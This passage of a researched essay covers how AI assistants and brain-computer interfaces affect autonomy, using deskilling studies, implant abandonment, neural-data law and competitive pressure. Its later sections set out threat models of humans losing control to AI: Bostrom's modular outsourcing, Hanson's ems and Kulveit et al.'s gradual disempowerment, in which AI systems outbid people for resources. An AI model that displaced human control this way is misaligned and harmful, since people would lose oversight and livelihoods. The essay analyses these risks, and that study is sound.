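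Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The company had an obvious interest in low numbers, and outsiders can't check the conversations. But the paper reports that a model Anthropic uses to train Claude did not reliably discourage disempowering answers, which reflects poorly on the company. The instructions to the rating models are public, so other companies could run the same analysis.

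### Lost skills and borrowed opinions

Transcripts can't show what would have happened without the AI, so controlled experiments are better evidence of cause. In a 2025 study, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey maths practice with a plain chatbot, a tutoring version or no AI. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version, which gave hints and held back the answers, raised practice scores by 127% and did little or no harm to exam scores.

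In a 2026 experiment done with Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar in adults. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than people who had the AI write the code, though they may already have been keener to learn.

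Neither experiment shows that people lose skills they already have, and the evidence for that is less rigorous. Before four Polish clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. This wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop.

People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The solicitor can forget how to format a footnote and still govern her life as well as ever. But if she can no longer tell whether a settlement is fair to her client, she has lost something she needs to act on her own values.

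AI can also shift opinions without arguing for anything. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and to say in a survey afterwards that they agreed with it. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased. The effect was modest, and it may have faded, since the survey came straight after the task. Still, the assistant, which only offered autocomplete suggestions, was a weak version of the implant that makes its user want what it recommends.

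### How technology can give autonomy back

For many disabled people, the danger to autonomy is having no device at all. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* points out that people who depend on carers for daily tasks may feel isolated and helpless. A man who can't speak or move may know exactly what he wants to watch on television but be unable to get the channel changed. On Raz's account, he is a little like the man in the pit. A BCI that lets him write, work and argue gives him options he didn't have, and on a relational account it also matters that he can answer back to other people.

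People sometimes want things from these devices that an engineer wouldn't guess. One man with tetraplegia, paralysis affecting all four limbs, named flying a quadcopter as the ability he most wanted to regain. The study *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes how he flew a virtual one around obstacle courses by attempting to move his fingers. He expressed feeling enabled and connected to other people. The project followed his priorities, which is a large part of self-government.

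Shared control can add to this freedom, because a person who had to direct every joint of a robotic arm would quickly become exhausted. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* reports that giving the machine more autonomy can greatly reduce the user's workload without making the task less accurate.

Good advice can strengthen self-government in healthy people too. The solicitor might tell her assistant in January that she wants to take two tenants' cases a month without a fee, and ask it to object when she fills her diary with paid work. When it objects in May, she is annoyed but drops a client. She has lived closer to her own values than she would have alone. The philosopher Joel Anderson calls the social support that autonomy needs "scaffolding", and Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, says that Anderson includes technology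 and the built environment in this support.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the opposite ideal to Plato and Aristotle, who linked the best human life with self-sufficiency. But if autonomy required doing without help, hardly anyone would have it, and the man with the quadcopter would become less autonomous as help allowed him to do more.

### What separates support from substitution?

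A carer who dresses a paralysed man in the shirt he asks for leaves him in charge, but one who picks the shirt because it is quicker takes a small decision away from him. Both carers do all the physical work, so the amount of help is a poor guide to whether he still makes his own choices. Help is support if the person's own values determine its purpose and the person can tell when it has gone wrong and correct it; otherwise it is substitution.

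By this standard, the solicitor's reminder about tenants' cases is support, even though it overrides what she feels like doing in May. The robotic arm is support as long as its user can put back the wrong block, but it would not be with a weight above 0.5 and no stop command. The solicitor's drafting assistant may or may not be support, depending on whether she still reads the letters carefully and skilfully enough to notice when one says something she doesn't believe.

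The scale that Sharma and colleagues use shows roughly how someone could move between the two. At the harmless end, the AI helps someone clarify her goals. Further along, she asks whether to send a message now, then regularly asks what she should do, and at the far end she hands over decisions in many parts of her life. No single request along the way looks like giving up her autonomy. Some people might also hand over decisions deliberately and be content with it, as some monks do when they vow obedience. That can be an autonomous choice, but it needs more protection than most because the person may gradually lose the ability to reconsider it.

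If an AI influences her values, both parts of the standard are hard to apply, because she would be judging its purposes with values it helped form. The obvious remedy is to compare her judgement with and without the AI. Doctors in the Netherlands did something like this with a Parkinson's patient in a case published in 2004. He could move when his stimulator was on but was manic and grandiose, and when it was off he thought clearly but was bedridden. They switched it off, established that he was competent to decide, and asked what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

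It was a terrible choice, but there is a good case for calling it his own. The solicitor could also decide without an assistant by putting it away for a month, and without an implant by having someone switch it off before each important decision. If artificial parts had replaced the tissue she once used to make decisions, she could not decide anything with them switched off.

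## Who would control the technology, and could people refuse it?

Even if the solicitor's implant served her values perfectly on the day she got it, she could still lose control of it to other people. Its supplier could change it, raise the price or withdraw it. A hacker could break into it. Her employer or the state could use it to read or steer her thoughts. And if enough of her competitors had implants, she might not be able to refuse one and still compete.

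### When the maker gives up

Some people with implants have already lost their supplier. The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave crude vision to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensitive cells. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a small processor, which reduced it to 60 points and passed them to electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches of light and dark, and some could make out the stripes of a road crossing. According to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022), more than 350 people received the implant.

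In July 2019 Second Sight wrote to users that it would stop making the device but would support them as before. The following March it ran out of money. It laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees, as Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports, and did not tell its users. One user, Ross Doerr, found out when he rang his therapist at the company. She had just lost her job, and she told him he wouldn't get his software upgrade. Later, when his doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, he couldn't find out whether an MRI scan was safe for him. Another user's video processor shattered, and he had to appeal to other people for a refurbished one.

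Nobody knows how many of the 350 were still using the implant by then, because some devices had already failed and surgeons had removed others. Terry Byland's implants still worked in 2022. Second Sight had some spare glasses and processors, but nobody could repair the part inside the eye. If that part failed, users could leave it in place or have surgery to remove it.

Second Sight doesn't seem to have acted out of malice, and Byland still praises how hard its staff worked. Powell and Zhou (2026), in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, explain that the company had hoped for 2,000 patients within five years of approval but took nearly a decade to reach 350. Those patients brought in about $32 million, compared with the nearly $300 million that investors and grant-givers had put in. Surgery and rehabilitation added about $350,000 to the price of each device.

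A company selling enhancements to healthy people might have far more customers and so be less likely to fail. But if it did fail, it could harm each customer more. Argus users went back to being blind, roughly where they had started. If an implant had replaced part of the solicitor's brain, losing it would leave her worse off than if she had never had it.

People who join trials of brain implants face a similar risk. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* explains that insurers can refuse to pay for the upkeep of an implant that is still experimental, and that its maker may stop producing parts or close. *Consent in flux* cites interviews with 44 researchers and participants, which found no clear standard on whether people should keep their devices when a trial ends. Specialists have agreed on a definition of abandonment, published in *Proceedings of the 12th annual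 deep brain stimulation think tank*, that includes failing to meet reasonable responsibilities for medical, technical or financial support during the device's labelled lifetime. Governments could help prevent abandonment by requiring makers to set aside money for support and to deposit their designs with someone who would release them if the company closed.

### What a healthy supplier could do

A supplier that stays in business can raise its price as users come to depend on the implant. Suppose an implant is worth £5,000 a year to the solicitor when she gets it. After five years her unaided skills have faded, and without it she would earn £15,000 a year less than she did before she had it. She would now pay up to £20,000 a year to keep a device that is no better than when she bought it. A rival supplier would hold the price down only if she could switch easily, and switching may mean another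 operation.

Changing the terms of an implant is also different from changing the terms of a film subscription, because the implant may have become part of the person. The philosopher Anders Sandberg asks in *Your eyes will be discontinued* what responsibility a company has for such devices. If the extended mind thesis is right, withdrawing the solicitor's device could be closer to injuring her than to ending a service.

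### Intruders

An intruder could copy what an implant records, stop it working or change what it does. Rafferty (2021), whose paper is mainly about dictatorship, notes earlier warnings about theft of passwords, blackmail and physical harm to people who depend on their devices. Phones and computers carry similar dangers, but the solicitor can put down her phone if it behaves strangely. If the implant can also write to her brain, she might mistake the intruder's influence for a wish of her own.

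Protecting a person's brain implant from hackers makes her more dependent on the company that made it. Someone has to keep fixing security flaws in the software, which usually means the company must be able to alter the device after the operation. If she blocks all updates so that the company can't change how she thinks, the implant becomes easier to hack. If the company closes, nobody fixes the flaws.

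### Employers who measure the brain

Some employers already monitor their workers' brains, though crudely. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes SmartCap headbands, which track how alert drivers and miners are. An electric power company in China has reportedly sent workers home or taken them off critical posts after sensors in their hats gave a warning.

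There is a good case for monitoring workers' brains with a headband where a tired driver could kill somebody. But a law firm could use a similar headband to measure how long its solicitors concentrate between breaks. Critics also worry that managers could eventually use brain data to gain an advantage in pay negotiations or stop workers forming a union. No headband can do that now, and even the implants that decode inner speech need the user to imagine the words deliberately. A crude measure can still do harm if a manager believes it. A solicitor might get a low score for attention while she was thinking hard about something that wasn't on her screen.

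### Could BCIs make a dictatorship permanent?

Dictators often fall because people who secretly oppose them, including their own officials, eventually act together. Rafferty argues that BCIs could prevent this. A state that could read minds would find its opponents before they spoke to one another. If it could also stimulate brains, it could punish hostile thoughts as they occurred or make people feel loyal, so that opposition never formed.

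The argument depends on several steps, and some are much weaker than others.

| Step | Kind | How doubtful is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Devices can detect attitudes that people are trying to hide | Technical | Doubtful: the best decoders work with willing users who help to train them |
| Devices can create loyalty, or punish the right thoughts | Technical | Very doubtful: nobody knows which patterns to write, though causing pain would be easier than causing loyalty |
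| Nearly everyone has a device, including officials and soldiers | Both | Doubtful while it takes surgery; more likely with headbands, which are much less precise |
| The regime controls the devices and their data | Political | Plausible: governments already demand data from technology companies |
| The regime can act on what it finds without crippling itself | Political | Uncertain |
| Nothing else brings the regime down | Political | Doubtful |

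Errors would be a serious problem for the regime. In a country of 100 million people where 100,000 would join a revolt, a detector that correctly identified 99% of rebels and 99% of loyal citizens would find 99,000 rebels. It would also accuse about 999,000 loyal citizens, or about ten for every rebel it found. Testing everyone it accused a second time would cut the false accusations to about 10,000 if the errors were independent. They might not be, because someone whose nerves set off the first test would probably set off the second.

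A ruthless state might not care. It could also benefit from a detector that hardly worked, because people who believed in it would try not to think about politics at all. In *No, we should not develop telepathy*, the economist Nicholas Decker discusses Conduit, a company trying to turn thoughts into text. He calls the technology potentially "the greatest aid of totalitarianism ever invented", but doubts that it will work well, because both people's thoughts and the measurements are so noisy.

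Such a regime could last a very long time, but the claim that it would last forever is harder to defend. Rafferty argues that stimulation would keep officials loyal and nuclear weapons would deter invaders. But whoever operates the system could use it against the ruler. Rulers also die, and a succession could split the people who control the devices.

Rafferty's most ambitious claim is that all free countries would eventually fall, because democracies would still sometimes collapse but dictatorships never would. Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the word "never". Suppose that every country starts out free and that a free country has a 0.5% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The share still free after t years is:

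0.995<sup>t</sup>

That leaves 61% of countries free after a century and 8% after five centuries. But if each dictatorship also has a 1% chance of becoming free again each year, the share of free countries settles at about two-thirds. Even a small chance of recovery would prevent the complete slide into dictatorship that Rafferty fears, although at 0.1% a year only about a sixth of countries would be free.

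Rafferty finds no reliable defence. Export controls worked moderately well for nuclear weapons because uranium is hard to get, but BCIs need no rare materials, and any country could buy a consumer model and take it apart. Governments could ban enhancement devices, but they have often dropped such protections in a crisis. He also considers promoting headbands that only read the brain, so that people might not want implants. This might delay a regime's ability to create loyalty, but it would give the regime more practice in detecting dissent.

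The argument probably assumes too much about the technology, but it gives a good reason to write legal limits early, because once a government can read its opponents' minds, it will be too late for them to campaign for privacy.

### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored recordings of his brain activity on its servers. He had accepted the terms of use, and he couldn't export his recordings without paying for a licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. It held that using such data for research required specific consent, even if the company had made the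 data anonymous.

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. The Recommendation, which Smedley (2025) describes as the first global framework of its kind, warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile their staff. It covers devices from design to disposal, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that it is not legally binding.

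The United States has no comprehensive federal law on neural data, and Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that Congress has passed none of the bills introduced so far. Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) explains that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies only when health insurers, certain providers and their contractors hold the data. HIPAA would protect a recording made at the solicitor's hospital but usually not one made by a headband she bought online. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which offers some protection if a company lies about what it does with brain data.

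Several states have gone further. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut as having laws that treat neural data as a distinct category. Delaware has since added neural data to the sensitive information its privacy act protects. Colorado, California and Montana passed their laws unanimously or nearly so. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), all three require businesses to let people delete their data, and Colorado and Montana require express consent before a business collects it.

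From January 2027, a California law also bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another bill that would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information altogether. Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026) quotes him calling that ban "a step too far".

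| Measure | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling | The constitution binds Chilean authorities; the ruling itself binds only the parties | How courts will treat other companies and devices |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nobody | Whether any government acts on it |
| HIPAA | Health insurers, certain providers and their contractors | Most consumer devices |
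| State privacy laws | The businesses each law covers | Differs by state, but mainly what happens after someone consents |
| California's workplace law | Employers in California | Uses for safety, tools without AI, and whether fines of up to $500 a violation will deter a large firm |

The definitions leave gaps too. Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. A company that read its customers' moods for other purposes might escape the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* notes that Connecticut covers only the brain and spinal cord. Its law would not cover a wristband that read signals from nerves in the arm. California excludes conclusions drawn from other kinds of data, although an AI might learn more about the solicitor's mood from her messages than from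 a headband.

These laws leave a bigger gap for anyone thinking of merging. They are mostly privacy laws, so they restrict what companies may learn from a brain but do little to limit how companies may affect it. They wouldn't stop a supplier from raising its price or withdrawing support. They also rely heavily on consent, which protects the solicitor only if she is free to refuse.

### When refusing costs too much

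Suppose the solicitor and a rival share 20 clients, and an implant costs as much as two clients bring in. If only one of them has an implant, that person attracts 16 of the clients. The table shows what each has left after paying for the implant, with the solicitor's result first.

| | Rival has no implant | Rival has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitor has no implant | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Solicitor has an implant | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

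She does better with an implant whether her rival has none (14 instead of 10) or has one (8 instead of 4). Her rival reasons the same way, so both get implants. They then share the clients equally, as before, but each is paying for a device. Nobody forced them to buy the implants, though both would have preferred that neither had.

Neither can easily go back. If the solicitor alone gives up her implant, she drops from 8 to 4, and perhaps lower if her unaided skills have faded. She now needs the device to keep her job, which gives its supplier and anyone who reads its data power over her.

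The result depends on the gains coming entirely at someone else's expense. If implants made legal work so much cheaper that the two solicitors could serve 30 clients between them, each would end with 13 after paying for the device, up from 10. Clients might also gain from faster and more accurate advice even if neither solicitor did, and better memory or reasoning could bring many benefits of this kind. So the pressure to enhance does not always leave people worse off, but each solicitor would feel it either way.

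The two could escape this pressure by agreeing not to enhance themselves, as athletes do when they accept rules against doping. Their profession would have to enforce the rule, which is hard if nobody can tell who has a device. Firms that weren't bound by the rule could also take their clients. Competition between societies would make a ban even harder.

### Ball: a liberty that may not include refusing

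Dean Ball, a technology policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, supports merging but worries about this pressure. In *Humanity's Next Leap* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), he argues that people will probably need some closer fusion with machines to cope with everything AI produces. He thinks devices worn outside the head may be enough.

Ball thinks that each person should decide whether and how to merge, with minimal government interference. He distrusts early regulation because heavily regulated parts of society tend to offer the fewest options, and he hopes that people will merge in many different ways. He also asks readers to judge the government they have rather than an ideal one, and doubts that the federal government of 2024 had any special authority over the future of the species. He suggests that regulating an AI in direct contact with someone's brain might be more like regulating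 thought than regulating aeroplanes. He therefore wants strong protection for people's computing tools and for data about their minds, and asks how warrants and subpoenas should apply to such data.

He believes refusing to merge is as much a basic liberty as merging, but he is not sure people will be able to refuse. Markets reward whoever performs best, and he expects those who merge to outcompete the rest, "perhaps comically so". He concludes that government will probably have to intervene in the long run to protect people who opt out.

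This admission weakens his case for leaving the matter to individuals at the start. In the table, when one solicitor freely chooses to merge, the other loses more by refusing. By the time the government stepped in, most voters and nearly all employers might have merged, and they would have little reason to pay to protect the minority who had not. Protecting the right to refuse would be easier while most people still wanted that right for themselves. Laws could, for example, stop employers from requiring implants for jobs that could reasonably be done without them, much as some laws already stop employers from using genetic tests.

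Such a law would protect the solicitor from an employer who demanded an implant, but not from clients who preferred a faster lawyer. To make refusal a real option, society would also have to guarantee a decent living to people who earned less because they refused. Ball doesn't say what kind of intervention he has in mind.

### Would the unenhanced still be equals?

Some people who want to merge may be unable to pay. Turner and Schneider warn that if only the wealthy can afford enhancements, a gap in intelligence could open between rich and poor. Prices might fall, as they did for mobile phones, but the first buyers could use their higher earnings to buy each new version before anyone else.

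Some philosophers fear a deeper inequality, in moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Most people think a mouse has some moral status, because it is wrong to torture one for fun. They think a person has more, because it is wrong to kill one person for medical research even if doing so would save several others. If greater abilities give people a higher status than mice, perhaps greatly enhanced people would have a higher status than the rest of us.

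In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), Allen Buchanan argued against the idea that enhancement would give some people a higher moral status. He found it most plausible that full moral status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to understand moral reasons and answer for what one does. A brilliant judge reasons better than most people but has no stronger right not to be killed. Someone with an implant would be further above the same threshold, and Buchanan could not see what a higher threshold would be.

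Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 that this failure of imagination proves little. A mouse can't understand what gives people a higher status than its own, so we shouldn't expect to understand what would give somebody a higher status than ours. He thinks radical enhancement is likely enough to create such "post-persons", and he concludes that making them would be wrong. People now sacrifice animals in research to cure human diseases, and post-persons might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people to meet a very great need of their own.

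Agar's argument gives no positive reason to think that even one higher status exists, and it would work equally well for any number of further levels, though he is right that we might fail to recognise one. Unlike the mouse, we can also understand a moral claim and object when somebody sacrifices us, and it is hard to see why a cleverer being's existence would make that objection matter less.

Even if Buchanan is right, enhanced people might treat others as inferior, as people have done throughout history without any difference in moral status. He also accepted that equal status does not guarantee equal rights. Children matter as much as adults, but they can't vote or sign most contracts, because the law requires a certain level of competence. If enhanced people ran society, they might raise that level. Ordinary contracts could become so complicated that a court would appoint someone to sign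 them for an unenhanced man, even though it still considered him everyone's moral equal.

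## How could humans be absorbed or displaced?

The unenhanced man's guardian might look after him very well, but the man would have no say in how his society was run. Something similar could happen to everyone, whether or not they merged with AI, and worse outcomes are possible.

### Four bad outcomes

| Outcome | What happens to people | Does it require a merger? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | They live on, perhaps in comfort, but no longer direct events | No |
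| Absorption | They persist as minor parts of larger systems | Yes, though constant reliance on an outside AI might be enough |
| Mindless continuation | The work their minds did carries on, but nobody is conscious | No: merged minds could gradually lose consciousness, or unconscious AI could outlast people |
| Extinction | They die out | No |

A solicitor is close to being absorbed if her AI assistant notices that a letter is due, writes it and needs her only to sign it. If clients stopped using human lawyers altogether, she would lose control by being displaced instead. She would have plenty of free time but no influence on the law.

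If people no longer direct events, they may be unable to stop machines from taking the land and energy that humans need to survive. Refusing to merge would protect them from being absorbed, but not from losing these resources.

### Handing over a mind in pieces

Bostrom described the most thorough kind of absorption in a 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution". The process starts with uploads, whose minds run as software, so they can buy a replacement for a single mental function.

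An uploaded solicitor might begin by renting an arithmetic module for her accounts, then one that words her letters better than she can, and eventually one that examines her goals and manages her affairs to achieve them. Each module makes her more productive, and solicitors who rent them take clients from those who don't, just as the two solicitors each felt they had to buy an implant.

Standard modules also work best with other standard modules. Each human mind stores what it knows in its own way, so if an upload has replaced some of her mental functions with modules, the ones she has kept fit poorly with them, and she has a reason to replace those too. Some uploads might still do their own thinking for pleasure, as people knit jumpers they could buy more cheaply, but Bostrom expects them to lose ground to uploads that don't.

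The end result is a network of modules that trade services with one another. It could be extremely intelligent and productive yet contain nobody who benefits. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such a society to a Disneyland without children.

Chalmers's argument about silicon brains gives little reason to expect that experience would survive here. It assumes that each chip does exactly what the living tissue did, but people would buy these modules because they work differently. The network might be conscious in some way of its own, but it would be unwise to count on that.

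The scenario also assumes that collections of specialists are more efficient than whole minds, which may be false. Dividing a task among specialists takes time, because someone has to explain each part and combine the results. But evolution adapted human minds to the limits of brain tissue, and it would be a coincidence if the same design were also best for software.

### How a small advantage adds up

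In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose much of what makes life good, such as music, play and friendly conversation. These activities may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, but among uploads they might only use up time that others spend working.

Suppose that uploads who have dropped one such trait start as 1% of the population and increase by 10% each period, while those who have kept it increase by 8%. At first there is one without the trait for every 99 with it. That ratio is multiplied by 1.10/1.08 each period, so the number of periods until the two groups are equal is:

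ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 250

| Periods | Share without the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 200 | 28% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 300 | 71% |
| 400 | 94% |
| 500 | 99% |

After 100 periods, 94% of the population still has the trait, and anyone who warned of its disappearance would probably sound alarmist.

Those who keep the trait also grow in number at first, and after 250 periods there would be more than 200 million times as many of them as at the start. But no population can grow like that for long, because it runs out of energy and hardware. Once the total stops growing, their numbers fall as their share shrinks. In a fixed population of a billion, the same change in shares would take them from 990 million to about 10 million after 500 periods.

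The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The trait costs more than it brings in.
- Copies or children inherit their type, and few of them switch.
- The gap in growth lasts for hundreds of periods.
- Both types compete for the same resources, and neither has a protected territory.
- Nobody intervenes.

How much the trait disadvantages uploads who keep it is the hardest of these to judge. If a sense of humour helps a team work together, uploads who dropped it would grow more slowly, so competition would preserve it.

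### Restraining the competition

Bostrom argues that if competition would otherwise eliminate what we value, only global coordination could prevent it. He calls a world with a single decision-making authority at the top a singleton. The authority could be a democratic world government or a dominant AI, provided nobody could successfully defy it.

In the example, it could stop the shares from changing without banning anyone, by taking a fifth of the faster type's growth each period to bring that growth down to 8%. It could also pay people to continue the activities that competition penalises.

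Such a tax would be easy to impose on 1% of the population but very hard to impose on 94%, so the authority would have to exist long before most people saw a need for it. But an authority strong enough to restrain all competition could become the kind of permanent dictatorship that Rafferty fears, with nobody outside it to correct its mistakes. If each period lasted a year, people would have a couple of centuries to try something weaker first, though they might have far less time if minds could copy themselves.

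### Hanson's society of copies

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, examines in unusual detail how competition might affect copied minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers can upload people and copy the uploads cheaply, and he calls each upload an em, short for brain emulation.

Copying workers would transform the labour market. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a company that needs a thousand programmers and could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. If the hardware for one em costs $100 a year and an em can earn $1,000, making another copy is profitable, and the new copies compete for work until pay falls close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of that cost, which here means at most around $400. He thinks this would happen by the time about a thousand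 people had been scanned and engineers had found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

Most ems would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. The solicitor would probably not be among them, since copies of a few outstanding lawyers could fill every legal job in the world.

At any moment, most ems would be "spurs", copies made for a task lasting a few hours. When a spur finishes, it ends or retires to run at a much slower speed. Slate Star Codex describes an em who spends every day on holiday. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for a day and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant leisure, yet 99.9% of these ems are working at any given time.

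According to the introduction to *The Age of Em*, ems (emulated human minds) would see ending a spur, a copy made for a short task, as a question of "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?" Ems who disagreed would be less useful as workers, so employers would make fewer copies of them.

A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, and the em economy might double every month or so. If the faster-growing type in the table doubled every month, it would make up more than half the population in a little under three years.

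Biological humans would lose their jobs and no longer be in control, but Hanson expects most of them to live comfortably on their investments, far from the hot, crowded cities where the ems' computers run. Their share of the world's wealth would fall, but their total wealth would rise quickly. He compares them to today's retirees, who are rarely killed or robbed.

### Why Hanson judges it less harshly

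Hanson's ems keep recognisably human minds. He assumes that brains are too complex and poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of adjustments. This rules out most of the outsourcing that Bostrom describes. Hanson thinks ems might become less interested in art, sex or parenting but would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He also expects competition to favour ems who are married, religious and agreeable, because such people are more productive.

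He also thinks their lives would be good. They would be poor, but in a virtual world they need never be hungry, ill or in pain. There would be billions of them, perhaps trillions, and he expects most to find life worth living. He asks readers to see this world as its residents would before condemning it, since our habits would have appalled many of our ancestors.

Hanson told MIT IDE that he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it. But when an Econlib (2016) post invited him to rate possible futures from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise), he gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the em era, and 4.9 if biological humans then went extinct within a year. He later insisted on Econlib that even a drop of 0.1 would be a huge harm, because the total value of the future is so large.

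In another Econlib (2016) post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that employers would copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. Hanson's predictions depend on ems behaving like typical humans, which is less likely if employers choose such unusual people. This selection also makes the ems' contentment hard to interpret. Copies who remember a life of leisure may be sincerely cheerful, but their employer gave them those memories to make them work well.

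Hanson's assumption that minds can't be reorganised may also fail fairly soon, because em scientists running at a thousand times human speed might work out how to do it. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, and Bostrom's outsourcing could then replace it.

The scenario is also partly outdated. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but AI has since advanced much faster than uploading. By the time the first em is ready for work, an AI may already do the job more cheaply. Ems would then face the same competition from AI as humans.

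### Losing influence without merging

Bostrom's and Hanson's scenarios require the ability to upload a brain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control if AI merely became a better and cheaper choice than a person for most of what people do. This could happen without any uploads, and without any AI deliberately seizing power.

People influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence depends even more on institutions needing them. Institutions have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative because they couldn't run without them. This is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

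Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, most of that pay would stop, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. The change might not look like a disaster at first. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete.

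Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, which limits what a ruler can do. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI also did the policing, the government could stop a protest before it became large enough to matter.

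Ideas have so far needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a successful idea could be. AI systems that wrote, recommended and repeated ideas among themselves could remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. When it is relative, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence on what happens. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America today, some of which have better means of expression than ever but are marginal in the countries around them. When it is absolute, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

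The second kind could end in extinction. The paper quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated in 2024 a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. This is one person's judgement, and the paper doesn't derive a probability of its own.

### How one failure spreads to others

If the economy stopped serving people, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people even more dependent on the government at a time when it needed them less. People who live on government payments have to worry that the government will withhold them, and they lack the leverage of taxpayers, who can threaten to withhold their taxes.

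Influence also spreads from one area to another, whether or not this helps people. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same to weaken rules that protect human workers, then use the extra profit to gain more influence.

This casts doubt on the comfortable retirement that Hanson predicts for biological humans. The paper cites Beren Millidge's point that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution rich and well connected, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. They still lived comfortably, which is roughly what Hanson expects for humans who lose power to AI. But the entrepreneurs needed human workers and customers, and an AI economy might need neither.

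Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and restricting AI ownership of property. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Would people let it happen?

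In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios like this leave out most of what usually happens when a new technology disrupts society. Jedlička criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms from AI accumulating until society collapses, for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline.

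His main objection is that people act on what they think is happening. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction can also defeat itself. If people become convinced AI is about to make them powerless, they may organise to stop it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting an AI breakthrough. This break could happen before the breakthrough or even prevent it.

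He gives examples of resistance, from English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. He also expects the change to happen at different speeds in different places. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls its companies.

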